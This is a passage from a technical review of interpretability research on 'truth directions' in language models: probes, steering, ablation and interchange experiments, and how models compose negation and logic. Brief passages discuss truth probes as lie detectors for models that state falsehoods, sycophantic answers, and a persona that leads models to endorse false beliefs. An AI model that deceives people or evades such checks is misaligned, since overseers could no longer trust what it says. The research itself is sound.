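| Likely and unlikely endings | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The best direction almost completely reversed the 13B model's labels for Spanish translations, even though none of the directions came from statements about Spanish. This was the first good evidence that a truth direction that transfers to a new topic can also control how a model labels statements on that topic.

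The two kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well, but in the 13B model, shifting activations along the difference of means had a much larger effect. Marks and Tegmark attribute this to the way logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel out other features. Their scaling rule makes a shift along the tilted direction less effective. In the worked example, the rule leaves the difference of means at (4, 0) and shrinks the corrected direction, which logistic regression approximates, to about (1.6, −2.0). Each shift raises its own probe's score by the required amount, but if the model uses only the first number, the tilted shift covers just 41% of the distance between false and true. In general, if the model uses only the component along the difference of means, this share is the squared cosine between the two directions, so a probe with a cosine of 0.5 would cover only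 a quarter of the distance. In the 70B model, logistic regression's disadvantage was much smaller, and it disappeared for the direction trained on plain cities.

The last two rows of the table make this result harder to interpret. In the 13B model, the difference of means between likely and unlikely endings moved false statements further (0.70) than the direction trained on both kinds of number comparison did (0.26), although a direction for likelihood shouldn't control judgements of truth. True translations are also far more probable as text than false ones, so some of the other directions may have worked by making statements look probable rather than true. Marks and Tegmark intervened only on affirmative translations. Intervening on negated ones, where truth and probability are negatively correlated, could have separated the two explanations.

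A probe's accuracy was also a poor guide to how much its direction would change the model's output. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training set made the 13B model's probe better at classifying translations, but cut its direction's effect on the output for false translations from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this.

### Steering a model's own answers

Labelling a statement in the prompt is a narrow task, and a model might consult a truth direction for it without using the same direction when it answers questions. Ying and colleagues tested question answering with Llama-8B and 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

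log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

They then added a truth direction to the output of layer 15 and recorded how much this difference changed. Domain-specific directions raised it by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the correct answer started out ten times as probable as the wrong one, the first change would make it about 10.5 times as probable, and the second about 9.3 times.

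Both effects were small, and they were largest where the model was already confident. In the tenth of questions where it was most confident, the domain-specific directions added about 0.10 and the general direction subtracted about 0.11. Almost nothing changed where the model had preferred the wrong answer. The gain came from making the wrong answer less probable, while the correct answer became no more probable. The domain-specific directions therefore strengthened existing preferences without correcting mistakes.

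Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction did harm because its training data mixed facts with sycophantic answers. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm, which supports this. But the test may also hide a real effect, because the intervention adds the same vector at every position, whichever answer the researchers are scoring. If the direction marks individual statements as true, adding it would make both answers look truer and might leave the difference between them unchanged. The experiment is a better test of whether the direction works as a general setting for truthfulness. It also used only one intervention strength, and another might have produced a larger effect or reversed it.

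### Removing truth directions from a persona

In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to speak as a European scholar living in 1500. The models endorsed 41% to 89% of a set of falsehoods that people believed at the time, up from a baseline of 3% to 6%. Truth probes also scored these falsehoods as truer than before.

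Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%, though it should have prevented most of the endorsements if the shift along those directions had caused them. For a persona that raised endorsements from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction in that effect would still leave them at about 57%. Ghosh also tried a probe at the position where the model produces its answer. Its scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Results were similar when the models wrote full sentences, and when Ghosh instilled the persona by fine-tuning a small set of added weights.

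The finding agrees with part of Sturgeon and colleagues' earlier work on historical characters, in which models spoke fluently in character while a truth probe still scored the character's false beliefs close to other falsehoods. The two studies differ on how far the probe's scores move, but in both, the model's answers seem to depend on something other than what the probe measures. Ghosh is fairly confident about the persona's effect across these models and less certain about the mechanism. The experiment tested only linear probes, so a non-linear representation of truth could still be involved.

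### Restoring suppressed answers in Minerva-7B

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) reports another negative result, for Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English text. The study presented 25 false claims in five ways. The model rarely accepted a claim when the prompt stated it openly and then asked for the truth, making one to four errors out of 25. It made 18 errors when the prompt took the claim for granted, as in a question about the population of "London, capital of France".

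Davide and Collovà used a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation would lead the model to produce. For 25 of the model's 29 wrong answers, they could still read the correct name from its activations. They then ablated various directions at every position in layers 19 to 29 and generated new answers.

| Direction removed | Answers corrected, of 25 | Outputs changed, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
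| The false name | 11 | 22 |
| A random direction of equal size | 0 | 7 |
| An unrelated word | 0 | 3 |
| The correct name | 0 | 12 |
| A truth probe | 0 | 3 |

Removing a random direction changed seven outputs, so a count of changed outputs alone would overstate the intervention's effect. Removing the correct name's direction disturbed about half of the outputs and corrected none, so the 11 corrections are unlikely to have come from disturbance alone. Removing the false name's direction did make three answers worse. The researchers also confirmed that their method removes the intended name. Among 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly, removing the correct name's direction made the name disappear from 99 answers, while removing a random direction did so in 3.

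Davide and Collovà conclude that readable information about truth need not control what a model writes. Their probe result supports this less strongly than the contrast of 11 to 0 implies. Linear probes for falsehood were most accurate at layer 10 (77%) and only about 61% accurate in the layers where they ablated the direction, so the model might have used the information in earlier layers. Davide and Collovà also fitted the probe by logistic regression, and removing a direction found this way can leave much of the difference between true and false in place.

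A more basic problem with the comparison is that it is unclear why deleting the probe's direction should help the model correct a false premise. The probe distinguishes prompts with a false premise from prompts with a true one, so deleting its direction would remove a sign that something is wrong with the prompt. Steering towards "this premise is false" would have been a fairer test. Deleting the false name's direction affects the output much more directly, because it makes that name harder to produce. Its success shows that a wrong word can block a correct one, but reveals little about how the model represents truth.

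### How fitting can select a direction that does nothing

A probe may fail as an intervention even if the model does use the property it reads. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trace one cause to the way researchers fit probes. They study regression probes, which predict a number instead of a true-or-false label. To see what such a probe learns, they describe activations using principal components, a set of perpendicular directions along which the activations vary independently. The weight on each component is then

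w = c / (σ² + λ/n)

Here c is the component's covariance with the target, σ² is the component's variance, n is the number of examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, the denominator is tiny for a component that hardly varies, so even a small accidental covariance produces a large weight. The numbers below are invented and assume a target with a variance of 1.

| | Component the model uses | Component the model ignores |
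|---|---|---|
| Variance | 4 | 0.0001 |
| Covariance with the target | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Weight, no penalty | 0.25 | 1 |
| Weight, λ/n = 1 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |

The second component has a correlation of only 0.01 with the target, about what chance would produce in 8,000 examples, but without a penalty it gets four times the weight of the first. The probe still predicts the target well because its score varies mostly with the first component, where a weight of 0.25 multiplies a standard deviation of 2. In the second, a weight of 1 multiplies a standard deviation of only 0.01. But the probe's direction lies mainly along the second component, so an interchange along it would transfer only about 6% of the difference in the first. With the penalty, it would transfer almost all of that difference.

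Emneby and colleagues looked for this pattern in Llama-2-7B with the birth years of 8,000 people. For example, they took the value along a direction for someone born in the 1980s, put it into the activations for a prompt about someone born in the 1920s, and checked whether the predicted decade changed. For comparison, they used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to have the intended effect.

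| How they found the direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error in the decade after the interchange | Variance along the direction | Angle to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, no penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 85° |
| Regression with a penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26° |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

Intervening with the probe that read birth years most accurately had no useful effect, since the error stayed at 13.7. The penalised probe cut the error by about half. Its direction was also close to the reference, although its training used interventions only to choose the size of the penalty.

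Testing on held-out people would have raised suspicion here, because the unpenalised probe's reading error rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on new ones. The same kind of test would not have raised suspicion in a small transformer trained on an artificial task. There, the unpenalised probe was about ten times as accurate on new examples as the penalised one, but moving activations along its direction had almost no effect on the output.

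These experiments concern birth years, and the theory covers regression rather than the logistic probes common in studies of truth. Still, they may explain Marks and Tegmark's results, because a probe's direction approaches the difference of means as the penalty grows. But an intermediate penalty worked best for birth years, so the difference of means may not be the best direction for steering.

Two other studies support this. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* fitted one probe before a step that rescales the activations and another after it. The two were equally accurate, but the one fitted before rescaling had only half the causal effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* split Bürger and colleagues' truth probe into many smaller features and ablated them in groups, with the model instructed to be truthful or deceptive. The features most aligned with the probe's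 weights were not reliably the ones that affected behaviour. Selecting features by their activity as well as their alignment found substantially more of those that did, which makes sense if a probe can put large weights on features that hardly vary.

### What a null result can mean

When an intervention changes nothing, the model may not use the truth of the statement for that task, but several other explanations come first.

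| Possible explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The intervention is too weak or does not work | Use the same method on something known to change the output |
| The direction misses what the model uses | Patch the whole activation at the same place and see whether the output changes |
| The position or layer is wrong | Patch whole activations at other positions and layers |
| Other copies of the information remain | Alter several directions, positions and layers at once |
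| The output could not have changed in the measured way | Check the unaltered rate for room to rise or fall |

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) shows why the first test matters. The study steered a model along a direction for its final answer, and included a check at the answer position, where steering towards another candidate should have worked. The check changed none of 400 answers, so the paper treats its steering results as uninterpretable. In a follow-up, swapping whole activations often changed which candidate the model mentioned next, but the eventual answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. Because an intervention can change one output without changing another, the choice of output to measure matters too.

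*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) illustrates the last row of the table. Steering one of its models produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at any dose, which rules out an increase in truthful answers of more than about 0.3 percentage points. But the model gave no truthful answers without steering either, so the experiment could not have detected a direction that made it less truthful.

Redundancy is a particular problem for ablation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that models recall facts through several paths, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Truth may also be redundant, since Ying and colleagues deleted one general truth direction and still found others. Ablating one of those directions might have no effect even if the model relied on all of them. Steering is less vulnerable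 because it adds a false signal to one copy and doesn't require the others to be absent, though intact copies could still outweigh it.

By these standards, the null result for Minerva-7B's probe is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the direction, since the experiment may have used the wrong layer, direction or kind of intervention. Ghosh's result is stronger evidence because it covers four model families, and the probe at the answer position can't have failed merely because it was far from the output. Still, the model could hold redundant copies of the information, or fitting could have distorted the directions. It would be useful to patch whole activations at the falsehood's last token, from a run without the persona into a run with it. If the model then endorsed far fewer falsehoods, the information that matters would be at that token and the truth probes would have missed it. If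 not, the persona probably affects the answer without changing how the model represents the statement at that token.

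## Changing the truth of one part to see whether the whole changes

If a model works out whether "A and B" is true from the truth of A and the truth of B, then altering only its representation of A should change its answer about the whole sentence according to the rule for "and". Changing A from true to false should flip the answer when B is true, but should have no effect when B is false, because the sentence was already false. The same change in A should have different effects with other operators.

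| A goes from true to false | "A and B" | "A or B" | "Exactly one of A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is true | True becomes false | Stays true | False becomes true |
| B is false | Stays false | True becomes false | True becomes false |

A general push towards the answer "FALSE" would also produce every result in the "and" column. The "or" column would reveal such a push, because "A or B" should stay true when A becomes false but B is true. Changing A from false to true in "A and B" would reveal a push towards "TRUE", because the whole sentence should stay false if B is false.

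A model that merely adds up the evidence for the two parts is harder to rule out, because with a lower cut-off for "or" than for "and" it would give every answer in the first two columns. But it could not give the answers in the last column, where the same change in A must make the sentence true when B is true and false when B is false.

The patch might also copy the wrong thing. By the end of a sentence, the activation may hold the truth of the whole as well as the truth of each part. A pair of false sentences can separate the two:

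- Base: Lyon is in Italy and Madrid is in Spain.
- Source: Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain.

The model's answer for the base sentence should change from false to true if the patch carries only the truth value of the first conjunct from the source, and stay false if it carries the truth value of the whole source sentence.

Li and colleagues intervened on conjunctions to support their linear compositionality hypothesis. They report that each conjunct's truth value can be read independently of the conjunction's, and that intervening on a conjunct affects the truth value of the conjunction. They need both results because a truth value that a probe can read may not affect the model's answer.

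If a model works out the truth of a conjunction from the truth of its parts, changing the truth of one part should affect the whole. But a general push towards "FALSE" could have the same effect. Stronger evidence would be an effect that appears when the other conjunct is true and disappears when it is false. Even that would establish the rule only for "and", and a model that just adds up the truth values of the parts could still follow it.

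### Whether a claim agrees with a premise

Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, tested changes that should flip the answer as well as changes that shouldn't. Each prompt contains one or three premises, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", followed by a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". The correct answer is T if the claim must be true, F if it must be false, and U if the premises don't settle it. This tests truth given the premises rather than factual truth, because the model couldn't have learned in training where John went.

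The paper proposes that models solve the task with three quantities:

- Matching, m, is 1 if a premise and the claim have the same subject, verb and object, and 0 otherwise.
- Relative polarity, ρ, is p × c, where p is +1 for an affirmative premise and −1 for a negated one, and c is the same for the claim.
- The answer depends on m × ρ, with +1 giving T, −1 giving F and 0 giving U.

For example, if the premise and the claim are both negated, ρ is (−1) × (−1) = 1 and the answer is T. If the claim is about PlaceB instead, m is 0 and the answer is U whatever the polarities, because polarity affects the answer only when the claim matches the premise.

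A model needs the same multiplication to judge a negated fact. The premise determines whether the event happened according to the text, so p corresponds to the embedded claim's truth value and c corresponds to "not".

Doan and colleagues first tested seven open-weight models on the task. Only Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini Instruct and Gemma 3 12B exceeded 85% accuracy on every part of it. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a common choice in studies of truth directions, answered T to nearly everything. They ran the causal experiments on Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, which were right 99% and 89% of the time with three premises. Negating the matching premise shifted Qwen3-8B's preference between T and F 37 times as much as negating an irrelevant one.

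### Copying one ingredient at a time

To find where a model keeps each quantity, Doan and colleagues used distributed alignment search. This method extends the interchange intervention from a single direction to a set of them:

x′ = x_base + BBᵀ(x_source − x_base)

The columns of B are 64 directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The formula replaces the part of the base activation that lies along those directions with the corresponding part of the source activation, and leaves the rest unchanged. If B picked out the first two numbers of a three-number activation, a base of (1, 4, 7) and a source of (−1, 2, 0) would give (−1, 2, 7).

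Training adjusts only B, leaving the model unchanged, until the copied part changes the answer as the hypothesis predicts. The researchers trained a separate B for each quantity at every second layer, using 700 events, and tested each one on 150 others.

A search that rewards right answers could easily find directions that carry the answer itself. To control for this, some tests use sources where copying different quantities leads to different answers. In the next table, the base premise and base claim are both affirmative and match, so the unaltered answer is T.

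| Source premise | Source claim | Source's own answer | Result of copying the claim's polarity | Result of copying the premise's polarity | Result of copying the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Negated | F | F | T | F |
| Negated | Negated | T | F | F | T |
| Negated | Affirmative | F | T | F | F |

The last three columns have different patterns, so a subspace whose results match the column for the claim's polarity in all three rows can't be carrying the premise's polarity or the answer. Other controls use a base whose events don't match, so the answer has to stay U even if the source's answer is T or F. These controls correspond to changing A in "A and B" when B is false.

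Doan and colleagues report the lowest success rate among the controls, so high scores on some controls can't make up for failure on another. An intervention that did nothing would score close to 0, because some controls require the answer to change. The figures below are percentages at the best layer for each position.

| What the intervention copies | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, answer position | Qwen3-8B, answer position |
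|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim's polarity | 77.0 | 88.1 | 52.4 | 13.3 |
| Premise's polarity | 68.3 | 70.2 | 41.7 | 15.3 |
| Whether the polarities agree | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| Whether the events match | 88.4 | 90.7 | 68.9 | 62.9 |

At the end of the claim, an experimenter can change the premise's polarity and the claim's polarity separately in both models, and the answer usually follows their product. By the answer position, Qwen3-8B has largely lost the separate polarities but still represents whether they agree. Its best layers at the end of the claim also fit this order, with layer 14 for the claim's polarity, layer 16 for the premise's polarity and for matching, and layer 18 for agreement.

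The near-perfect scores for agreement are the least informative in the table. When the events match, "the polarities agree" and "the answer is T" always coincide, and the researchers acknowledge that their controls can't distinguish them. The lower scores for the raw polarities are better evidence of composition, because the experimenters change only one component and the model computes the rest.

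Training a subspace to have an effect might create a route that the model doesn't normally use. To check this, Doan and colleagues replaced the contents of each learned subspace with contents from randomly chosen examples. For the raw polarities at the end of the claim, accuracy fell 36 to 50 percentage points more than when they did the same to 64 random directions. The models therefore seem to rely on these subspaces even without any intervention.

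### Whether matching and agreement combine freely

If matching and agreement are separate quantities, it should be possible to copy them from different texts. Doan and colleagues started from prompts with no matching premise, where the model answers U. They copied "the events match" from one source and the agreement value from another, which also had no matching premise and so also had the answer U. With both copied, Qwen3-8B gave the predicted answer 98.5% of the time when it was T and 92.3% when it was F. Phi-4 Mini did so 92.3% and 62.8% of the time. Copying only one of the two quantities never succeeded more than 12.5% of the time.

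A second experiment limits what this can show. The researchers began with prompts in which the events match and copied only the agreement value from a source in which they don't. When the source and base had the same value, the answer should have stayed the same, but it did in only 0.1% to 13.5% of cases. When the values were opposite, the answer reversed as predicted more than 99% of the time. The patch therefore usually changed the answer, whichever value it was meant to copy.

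The training examples probably explain this. Whenever a matching base was paired with a non-matching source, the source had the opposite agreement value, so the search was never penalised for finding directions that reverse the answer whenever the source doesn't match. Doan and colleagues point out that another subspace might carry agreement in both situations, or that the model might not compute agreement at all when the events differ, since it doesn't need it. They therefore claim only that matching and agreement interact, not that the model literally multiplies them.

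### How far the result extends beyond its template

Doan and colleagues trained every subspace on sentences with "did not", then tested the subspaces without retraining on "didn't", "never", "did not ever", "failed to" and "it is not the case that". Copying agreement from a "did not" sentence into one with another form succeeded at least 98.3% of the time. "Failed to" contains no negation word, so the subspace can't be a detector for "not". The raw polarities were less stable. With "failed to", the lowest control score for the premise's polarity in Phi-4 Mini was 50.3%.

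The test on ordinary text gave a weaker result than its main figures suggest. MNLI is a collection of naturally occurring sentence pairs, each labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other. The researchers found 155 sets of four pairs in which adding or removing a negation changes the label as the hypothesis predicts. Qwen3-8B classified 80% of these pairs correctly and Phi-4 Mini 55%.

| Opposite agreement value copied into MNLI pairs | Phi-4 Mini | Qwen3-8B |
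|---|---|---|
| Preference between T and F reversed, answer position | 84.6% | 91.4% |
| Preference between T and F reversed, end of claim | 62.0% | 41.4% |

At the answer position, the subspace may carry only the decision to say T or F, which a model would presumably represent in much the same way for any text. Transfer was much poorer from the end of the claim, where the models represented the separate polarities in the artificial sentences. The MNLI results are therefore good evidence that models represent the decision in natural text as they do in the artificial sentences, but much weaker evidence that they reach it the same way.

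The hypothesis does not account for quantifiers. "No one visited PlaceA" rules out "John visited PlaceA", but the two have different subjects, so the hypothesis predicts U instead of F.

### Keeping track of who did what

A model could match a claim to a premise in these prompts without knowing which subject goes with which object, because the irrelevant premises share no subject, verb or object with the claim. It could simply check whether all of the claim's words appear somewhere in the premises. This shortcut would fail if the premises were "John visited PlaceB" and "Mary explored PlaceA" and the claim were "John visited PlaceA", because the premises contain every word of the claim but neither states it.

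Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, study this earlier stage of composition, in which names and attributes combine into a proposition. From the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." they aim to recover the propositions WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). A list of the names and jobs would not be enough, since "Greg is a physicist. Laura is a nurse." yields the same list. Their probes read names and attributes separately and then pair those that the model has bound together.

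A propositional probe recovers what a statement is about, whereas a truth direction only scores the statement as a whole. Feng and colleagues hope to use propositional probes to detect when a model's response departs from what it was told. They hypothesize that models represent the text they are given faithfully even when they answer unfaithfully.

Each of the two kinds of probe misses something the other captures. A probe that only pairs names with attributes could recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) from "Greg is not a nurse", because that sentence also links Greg to nursing. A truth direction that worked on negated statements could supply the missing polarity for well-known facts, but not for Greg, because the model has only the text's information about him. Doan and colleagues' polarity subspaces are closer to what the first probe needs, because they record whether the text affirms or denies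 an event.

### Following a change from a premise to a conclusion

Schouten and colleagues tested whether changing the apparent truth of a premise changes that of a later hypothesis. They used science questions whose premises the text had called "correct". In layers 8 to 14 of Llama2-13b, they moved the activations at that word and the following full stop towards "false" along a truth direction, by the distance between the average true and average false activations. They then used the same direction to estimate the probability of the hypothesis.

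Hypotheses that the premise supported became less probable, and hypotheses that it contradicted became more probable. The largest change was a fall of about ten percentage points for supported hypotheses. The effect depends on whether the premise supports or contradicts the hypothesis, because merely passing the premise's lower score on to later sentences would not move the two kinds in opposite directions.

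It is less clear that the effect depends on the premise's truth. Supported hypotheses tend to start above 0.5 and contradicted ones below it, so any damage that made the premise less informative would pull both towards 0.5. Correct reasoning would do much the same, because a false premise should remove support for a hypothesis without making it false. "Therefore" has no truth table, unlike "and", so the test has no exact answer to check. The direction of the push did matter, since pushing along logistic regression's direction had less effect than pushing the same distance along the difference of means. Pushes in random directions would give a better idea of how much of the ten points is damage.

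Tasks in formal logic have exact answers. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) used prompts such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where ¬ means "not". The correct answer is "True". A partner prompt makes B true, which changes the answer to "False". They ran the partner prompt, replaced the activation at one token and one layer with the one from the original prompt, and measured how far the answer moved back toward "True". They did this with four models and 11 rules of logic.

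In Qwen3-8B, the place where this worked moved through the prompt as the layers went by.

| Layers | Where restoring the activation had most effect |
|---|---|
| Early | The words "True" and "False" in the facts |
| Middle | The last token of the expression |
| Late | The last token of the query |

Most other tokens had almost no effect. This pattern would appear if a model evaluated the expression where it ends and then sent the result to the query. Chen and colleagues also removed whole blocks of text from the computation, layer by layer, and found the same order of facts, then expression, then query in all four models. The order stayed the same when the prompt gave the expression before the facts.

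However, the pairs of prompts can't show whether the activation at the end of the expression holds the value of the expression or just the value of B on its way to the query. In almost all of the pairs, the researchers had searched for a change of facts that flips the answer, so B and the whole expression change together. The design also leaves out changes to B that shouldn't affect the answer. If A is false, "¬A or ¬B" is true whatever B is, so restoring B's old value shouldn't change the answer. If it did, that would suggest that the model was passing B along without applying the rule.

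The paper also reports that restoring the activation at the original "True" or "False" in late layers still changed the answer, especially on prompts that need two steps. Across rules and models, this late effect was larger on harder problems, with an average correlation of 0.45. This fits poorly with the idea that the value of the expression replaces the facts. The models seem to use the raw facts again when they haven't settled the answer earlier.

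Chen and colleagues identified attention heads that retrieve facts from the prompt. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the output of 64 such heads with its average reduced the margin between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by 0.74. Doing the same to 64 heads with no assigned role raised the margin by 0.04. The difference was much less clear in Llama-3.1-8B, where every kind of targeted removal had a similar effect, and in Mistral-7B, where removing random heads also did serious harm.

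Some of these prompts use a simple form of nesting, defining C as "A and B" and then asking about "C or D". Qwen3-8B answered 88% of two-step prompts correctly when the facts came first, about the same as for one-step prompts. But its accuracy was 99% on prompts built around "A or not A" and only 64% on prompts built around "A and not A". A model that reliably applied the rules for "not", "and" and "or" would do well on both. The causal experiments can't explain such errors, because they use only the pairs that a model answered correctly in both versions. With the facts first, those made up 75% of the pairs for Qwen3-8B and 35% for Mistral-7B.

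### When a correct combination does not reach the answer

A model may combine the parts correctly at one stage and lose the result at another. *How Language Models Process Negation* studies this with prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", where "mammal" is a correct continuation and "frog" is not. The dataset contains 162 questions in four wordings and pairs each negated prompt with one without the negation.

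Six open-weight models preferred the correct word on 92% to 97% of the plain prompts but on only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Adding the negation moved the preference in the right direction 95% to 98% of the time, though often not far enough to change which word the models preferred. The accuracy near 50% therefore does not mean that "not" had no effect.

The paper attributes errors on negated prompts to attention in the later layers, which promotes words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" after "amphibian". To test this, the researchers let the last position attend only to itself and the first token from a chosen layer onwards. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B. They picked the layer that scored highest on those same prompts, which somewhat inflates the result, and about a third of the answers were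 still wrong. Still, removing this attention made the models better at negation, which is hard to explain unless earlier layers had already partly processed it.

A model could process "not an amphibian" by suppressing everything connected with amphibians, or by constructing a representation of the phrase that makes suitable alternatives more likely. In Llama-3.1-8B, the early layers link "not" to the word it negates, and attention around layer 14 then carries information to the end of the prompt. This attention output made "solid" more likely after "not gas", and "America" more likely after "not in Asia".

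| Mechanism | What counted as evidence | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | A strongly promoted word related to "not Y" | More than 80% |
| Suppression | A strongly demoted word related to "Y" | More than 30% |

The standard for construction was lenient because it required only one related word among the ten most promoted in any of nine layers, and another language model judged which words were related. The researchers applied the same method to suppression, so the comparison between the two rows is more trustworthy than either figure alone. They conclude that models do both but rely more on construction.

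Constructing "solid" from "not" and "gas" is a kind of composition, because neither word alone implies "solid", but it operates on concepts rather than truth values. "Solid" is one of several things that aren't gases, and a model might have learned it as the usual opposite of "gas", much as it learns that "hot" goes with "cold". A model could judge a negated fact such as "Paris is not in Italy" without considering where else Paris might be, because it only has to reverse the truth value of "Paris is in Italy".

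*From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* used a separate program to combine a model's evidence about the parts of "and", "or" and "neither/nor" answers. This raised macro-F1, an accuracy measure averaged over the possible classes, from 48.3 to 77.0 on one set of questions and from 47.0 to 75.6 on another. Because the program works outside the model, the gains don't show whether the model never combined the parts, or whether it combined them and an association then overrode the result, as with "not an amphibian".

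## What the direction represents

A direction that separates true statements from false ones, and can even change a model's answers, might represent something that usually accompanies truth rather than truth itself. The table lists four such alternatives, each with a test that would distinguish it from truth. Where the table gives two sentences, the score is for the second.

| What the direction might track | Test | Score if it tracks truth | Score if it tracks the rival |
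|---|---|---|---|
| The model's belief | Any false statement that the model has learned as true | Low | High |
| Plausibility of the text | Paris is not in Peru. | High | Low |
| Agreement with the context | Everyone here agrees that Paris is in Italy. Paris is in Italy. | Low | High |
| Association between the words | Toronto is the capital of Canada. | Low | High |

For most purposes, a direction that tracks the model's belief would be a success, unlike one that tracks any of the other three. A lie detector, for example, depends more on what the model believes than on what is true, because a model that states a falsehood it believes isn't lying.

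But it is hard to find out what a model believes without relying on the probe. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". This is false, but a model that never learned about Bissau has no view on it. If researchers label the statement "false" and train a probe on it, they are looking for a judgement the model may never have made.

### Why accuracy and consistency are not enough

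Levinstein and Herrmann argue that more labelled data can't ensure that a probe tracks truth rather than something that coincides with it. Researchers can train only on statements they can label with confidence. This rules out "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices", and leaves mostly settled facts that are easy to check and widely believed. On these statements, a probe for "true and easily verified online" or "accepted by the scientific community" would do just as well as a probe for truth. Adding negated statements rules out one alternative, "true and contains no negation", but many others remain.

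Arithmetic could help test whether the direction represents truth or common belief. For example, "3,517 × 29 = 101,993" is true, but hardly anyone has an opinion about it. The test only works if the model can do the multiplication, and it may not be able to.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that methods without labels, such as contrast-consistent search, can't isolate truth. These methods look for scores that are logically consistent, and other properties can be consistent too. For any statement x and any property P, they point out that

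Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

This identity is correct, but contrast-consistent search checks a different sum, the score of a statement plus the score of its negation. If x is true but few people believe it, neither x nor its negation is "true and commonly believed", so both scores are low and the search would penalise them.

Their conclusion still holds, because Herrmann and Levinstein's later paper gives a better example, which is truth in some other possible world. In a consistent story where Paris is in Italy, "Paris is in Italy" is true and "Paris is not in Italy" is false. Truth in the story follows every rule for "not", "and" and "or", so a probe that passed every logical test might still not track truth in the actual world.

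A third objection is that a probe's output may not reflect what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts stock prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's tips, but the uncle doesn't believe them and invests according to his own tips. Similarly, a probe that reads information the model never uses can be accurate without reporting the model's beliefs.

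### How predicting text could produce a truth signal

A language model learns to predict text, so it isn't obvious why it would represent truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If so, distinguishing true statements from false ones would help a model predict what comes next.

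Their evidence from real text comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were labelled certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if false events were scattered at random. However, the labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened. In "The army did not attack", the attack is labelled false, but the sentence may well be true. The result therefore shows that denials cluster, which is only indirect evidence about whether false statements do.

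To study the idea under controlled conditions, Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial texts made of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France Paris Italy Rome". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. After "France Paris Italy", the model should confidently predict "Rome". After "France Madrid Italy", it should spread its prediction over many words. If there are many possible attributes, a model that ignores whether the first pair is true pays an average extra cost of

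H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit per text when half of the texts are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are, so the incentive to track truth is small but not zero when falsehoods are rare.

The simplest version has one attention layer, which gives equal weight to each word so far, followed by a normalisation step that divides the activation by its length. Training gives the words opposing effects:

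- "France" adds a vote for "Paris" as the next word and subtracts a marker for "France".
- "Paris" adds the marker for "France" and subtracts the vote for "Paris".

After "France Paris", these effects cancel if they are equally strong. After "France Madrid", four entries remain: a positive vote for "Paris", a negative vote for "Madrid", a positive marker for "Spain" and a negative marker for "France". Suppose each of these has size 1, and the activation also contains an entry of 1 for the current word and another for its position.

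| | "France Paris" | "France Madrid" |
|---|---|---|
| Position entry before normalisation | 1 | 1 |
| Leftover entries | None | Four |
| Length of the activation | √2 = 1.41 | √6 = 2.45 |
| Position entry after normalisation | 0.71 | 0.41 |

The position entry is initially the same for the true and false pairs, but after normalisation it is larger for the true pair, so a linear probe can separate them. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that no linear probe could separate them in this model without normalisation. This step also makes the model less confident about the next attribute after a false pair, as good prediction requires.

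They then trained all the parts of a one-layer model, using 512 subjects and texts that were 99% true. Within 1,000 batches of training examples, the model had memorised more than 99% of the facts. A linear truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the model began to lower its confidence in the correct second attribute when the first was false. The signal still appeared when 99.9% of the texts were true, but not when all of them were.

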